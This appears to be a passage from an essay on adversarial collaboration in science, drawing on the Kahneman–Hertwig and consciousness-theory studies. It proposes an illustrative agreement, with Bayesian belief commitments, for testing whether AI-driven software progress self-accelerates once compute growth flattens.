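| Experiment | Unrelated categories that students also judged | Bank tellers | Clearer wording | Whose prediction was right |
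|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 40.2 | Kahneman's |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig's |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 22.8 | Kahneman's |

Nobody had expected the unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, to matter so much. Hertwig concluded that experimenters could make the error appear or disappear by choosing different categories. Kahneman concluded that people reason more carefully when they see only one item. Each man conceded something, but neither gave up his main view. A 2021 replication listed in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

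Mellers and colleagues drew up eight rules from the experience, and several would suit the dispute about AI. Both sides should look for results that would change their minds at least a little, and say how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter should record these statements and control the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses. Everyone should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. (The three presented their method as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they credited Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used it in 1988.)

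All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations gave messy results, and both sides made wrong predictions in each. He came to see this as desirable. Researchers tend to choose experiments that are likely to support their own theory, while an opponent pushes for ones that might contradict it.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when certain brain regions, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, broadcast information about it across the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. The theory's proponents expect this network to be mostly at the back of the brain.

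Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods. The theories' proponents had helped to set the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but only neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. For two of the three methods, these researchers used a third of the participants to settle the details of the analysis, then tested the predictions on the rest. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan four months before the consortium announced its results.

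| Subject | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | Predicted a role for the front. Researchers could tell faces from objects there, but mostly not which way a face was turned | Predicted that the back would be enough. Adding data from the front did not help researchers identify the image |
| Timing | Predicted bursts at the front when an image appears and when it vanishes. None of 655 electrodes showed both as predicted | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image is visible. 25 of 657 electrodes showed it |
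| Connections | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and regions specialised for faces or objects. The planned analysis found none, but an exploratory one did | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back. It was only brief |

The consortium declined to name a winner and let each side publish its own interpretation. A bitter argument had already begun. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the study for a journal, complained that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. According to The New York Times (2025), he then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that the letter was partly a reaction to news coverage that presented the theory as a leading one.

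Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle.

The critics had not signed the agreement, so it did not bind them. They also had a point about what the study tested, since Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily test either theory's mathematical or computational core and tested its claims about the brain instead. A theorist could therefore revise those claims and keep the core. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) calls all three predictions "quite peripheral" because they concern neural activity. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) warns that expensive, years-long tests may fail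 to eliminate any theory, because scientists normally revise their theories in response to evidence. Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026).

The two sides should say whether a failed prediction would count against their central claim or only against one version of it. For example, a proponent who loses a bet about how soon AI will write most code could give up that forecast and still expect progress to compound.

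### When the agreed test is peripheral

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) explains how the search for a fair test can lead to a weak one. The experiment it describes is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration among three theories of consciousness. To compare all three, an experiment needs a prediction from each. A theory that says little about the subject needs extra assumptions to produce one, and its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction. Opponents may also compromise on an experiment because everyone can predict something about it, even though it is peripheral to their theories.

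In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, a moving pattern makes a stationary target disappear from a person's awareness. People then either move their eyes to the target or keep them still while the researchers move the whole display to give the eye the same input. Active inference predicts with high confidence that people will see the target again sooner if they move their eyes. The other two theories predict, with less confidence, either the same result or no difference.

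The confidence of each prediction affects how much a result counts for or against a theory. Suppose one theory gives the effect a 90% chance and a rival gives it 60%. If the effect appears, the likelihood ratio favours the first theory by only 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio favours the rival by 4 to 1, so the experiment could weaken the first theory much more than it could support it.

INTREPID's organisers therefore planned several experiments, each focused on a different theory, and asked the leaders of each theory to record their confidence in every prediction. They will judge the theories only after all the experiments are complete. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes another of the experiments and plans to use the Bayesian method proposed by Corcoran and colleagues to combine the results. For the eye-movement experiment,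 laboratories in Melbourne and Jena will each analyse the data with their own software. They can change the protocol only if both teams and the leaders of all three theories agree, and they must publish the reason. The laboratories were still collecting data in December 2025.

Both sides of the AI dispute would be tempted to make the same compromise. They could easily agree to test whether AI will beat most existing benchmarks by 2028, because both have forecasts about it, but neither side's view on whether AI progress is accelerating itself depends on the answer.

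### Do opponents change their minds?

Kahneman's experience made him doubt that people change their minds about anything important. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) got more varied answers from 29 scholars across 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a complicated answer, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

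These figures probably overstate how often collaboration works. All the respondents came from finished or nearly finished projects, and none from abandoned ones. Isch and colleagues had contacted 87 people. If none of the other 58 had seen any beliefs change, the share who had would be about 11%. The survey asked whether either side had shifted, so some who reported a change may have meant their opponent. No respondent thought the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had changed too little.

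Still, 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again, and most thought the work was better than their other research. They advised choosing opponents carefully, using a neutral arbiter and writing an agreement that serves "almost as a contract". Some arbiters had moved opponents into separate email threads to negotiate with each side alone. One had analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she could not favour anyone.

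AI systems can help with some of this work. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported on a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Language models extracted each side's claims from the debate, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined into two preregistered studies. People overestimated more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in their own community. After the two sides saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

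The study did not compare this process with ordinary adversarial collaboration, so we don't know how much the language models contributed. The models were also meant to make the process seem fairer by acting as impartial observers. That would be harder in a dispute about AI progress, where the model's developer may have an interest in the answer. The two sides could use models from several companies to draft the terms and let people decide any disagreement.

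### A model agreement

The agreement below is about what happens to software progress once chip supply levels off, where the two views' predictions differ most clearly. Its terms and numbers are illustrative. As in earlier examples, the proponent starts with an 80% probability that the self-acceleration view is right and the sceptic starts with 10%.

| Term | What the two sides write |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Self-acceleration: AI's contribution makes software progress compound even when computing power for research is flat. Input-driven: it does not, whether AI adds little or provides a one-time speed-up |
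| Trigger | For two years in a row, three named companies each increase their experimental compute by less than 10% a year. The same limit applies to the chips that run their AI researchers |
| Measure | The pace of software progress in the second flat year, divided by the pace in the year before the first. Pace means the logarithm of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on private tests. The compute behind any model used for distillation counts too. The result is the median of the three companies |
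| Dates | Both sides sign by 31 March 2027. If 2028 is the first flat year, they compare 2029 with 2027, and the adjudicators rule by 31 March 2030. The agreement lapses if no flat year has begun by 2031 |
| Data source | Quarterly growth figures from the companies, which an outside auditor confirms |
| Background assumptions | When the first flat year begins, AI leads at least half of research tasks at each company. No company pauses its research for more than 60 days in any of the three years. The companies' chip counts include chips they rent |
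| Adjudicators | Each side picks one, and those two pick a third who has published no forecast on the question. The majority decides |
| Missing data | Two companies are enough. With only one, or if a background assumption fails, the test is void |
| Reports | Within 30 days of the ruling, each side publishes the probability it committed to for that outcome. It may add a different probability, with its reasons |

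A single input-driven hypothesis is good enough here, because progress should slow down whether AI adds little or provides a one-time speed-up.

If software improved threefold in the year before compute levelled off and 1.7-fold in the second flat year, the result would be about 0.5. The two sides can use the growth models from earlier sections to calculate what result to expect. The first three rows below assume that human staff numbers keep growing at their usual rate.

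| Scenario | Expected result |
|---|---|
| AI has just doubled the pace but adds no more; Ho and Whitfill's figures | 0.29 |
| AI adds little; Ho and Whitfill's figures | 0.49 |
| AI adds little; Greenblatt's figures | 0.60 |
| AI does all the research and r is 0.8 | 0.71 |
| AI does all the research and r is 1.2 | 1.39 |

The test needs two years of flat compute because the scenarios' predictions take time to diverge. In the first year, the second scenario would give 0.74 and the last would give 1.10, and the data could easily be too noisy to tell these apart. Letting compute grow by up to 10% a year would barely affect the test, since it would raise the result in the second scenario only from 0.49 to 0.52.

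These calculations suggest three possible outcomes: the pace slows (below 0.65), holds (0.95 or more) or falls in between. Each side then states how likely the three outcomes are under each hypothesis and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the belief it will report.

| Outcome | Proponent: chance if self-acceleration / if input-driven | Sceptic: chance if self-acceleration / if input-driven | Proponent will report | Sceptic will report |
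|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace holds | 65% / 5% | 60% / 10% | 98% | 40% |
| In between | 25% / 25% | 25% / 30% | 80% | 8% |
| Pace slows | 10% / 70% | 15% / 60% | 36% | 3% |
| Void | Not stated | Not stated | 80% | 10% |

The two sides don't have to agree on the probabilities, but they should check that the test would still be useful if they disagree. In this example they start 70 percentage points apart. Based on their own forecasts of the outcomes, the proponent should expect a valid test to narrow the gap to about 56 points, and the sceptic should expect it to narrow to about 49. Real opponents may narrow it much less, as happened in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk.

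The sceptic promised to raise their probability for the self-acceleration view from 10% to 40% if the pace holds. They can keep that promise and still think the view is more likely wrong than right, and anyone can check whether they changed their estimate as agreed.

A void test leaves both beliefs where they were, but missing data might itself be evidence. A company whose progress was accelerating would have a strong reason to stop sharing its figures. If the proponent thinks a withdrawal would be three times as likely under self-acceleration, the two sides should record that ratio in the agreement before anyone withdraws. After a withdrawal, the proponent would then report 92% instead of 80%. The sceptic might think companies withdraw for many reasons and stay at 10%.

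### What could still go wrong

The side that dislikes the result may attack the tests. A sceptic could complain that companies had tuned their models to them, and a proponent could complain that they missed the abilities that had improved most. Keeping the tests private helps with the sceptic's complaint. To address the proponent's complaint, the two sides have to agree on the exact tests and scores before they sign. These have to include scores that only large models can reach, because some methods help much more at large scale.

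A trial run would reveal many of these problems early. Cogitate's researchers settled their analysis using part of their data, and the two sides could similarly each calculate the pace for 2025 and 2026 before signing. If their results differed widely, the measure would need a more precise definition. They should also name one backup measure, to be used only if the adjudicators find that the main one has failed, for example because the tests leaked. Otherwise each side could choose whichever measure supported its view.

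A new assumption is harder to guard against. A failed prediction means that the theory or one of the assumptions behind it is wrong (*The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, 2025), so a theorist can always blame an assumption. If the pace slows, the proponent may say that AI was not yet good enough at research. The agreement partly rules this out by requiring AI to lead at least half of research tasks before the test begins. Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 was 26%. A proponent who thinks half is too low should ask for a higher figure before signing, even though this could delay the test by years.

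If the pace holds, the sceptic may say that researchers had a backlog of good ideas to use up. But the sceptic's 10% chance that the pace would hold under the input-driven view already has to cover every such explanation, including those nobody thought to list in advance. To keep the probability of self-acceleration at 10% after the result, the sceptic would have to claim that the chance of the pace holding under the input-driven view had been 60% all along.

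A smaller correction might be reasonable. If adjudicators agreed that there had been an unusual backlog, the sceptic might double the 10% to 20%, which would give a likelihood ratio of 3 and a final belief of 25%. The agreement lets the sceptic publish that number beside the promised 40%, so readers can judge whether the explanation justifies the 15-point difference. This seems better than forbidding new explanations, because some will be right.

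A result close to a threshold is another problem, because thresholds are always partly arbitrary. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025), an adversarial collaboration with a referee, set 20% as a worrying level of student support for restrictions and called the figure "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". In the model agreement, a result of 0.94 would leave the sceptic at 8%, while 0.95 would require the sceptic to move to 40%. Both sides would therefore fight over every detail of the calculation.

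The sides can avoid this by adding a rule about measurement error. The adjudicators would estimate the chance that the true result falls into each range, and each side would average its promised beliefs using those chances as weights. Suppose the estimate is 0.93 with a standard error of 0.1. There is then about a 42% chance that the true result is at least 0.95 and a 58% chance that it is in between. The sceptic would report

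0.42 × 40% + 0.58 × 8.5% ≈ 22%

and the proponent would report 88%. If the estimate were 0.97, they would report 27% and 90%. An argument over a few hundredths would then affect the sceptic's report by about five points instead of 32.

If the result is clearly in between, at 0.8 for example, the two sides will have learned almost nothing from the test, and the gap between them will have widened slightly. Both put the chance of this outcome between 25% and 30%, so they should plan for it. Following Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman's rule, each side could propose one further test within six months, with the same adjudicators and a new table of promised beliefs.
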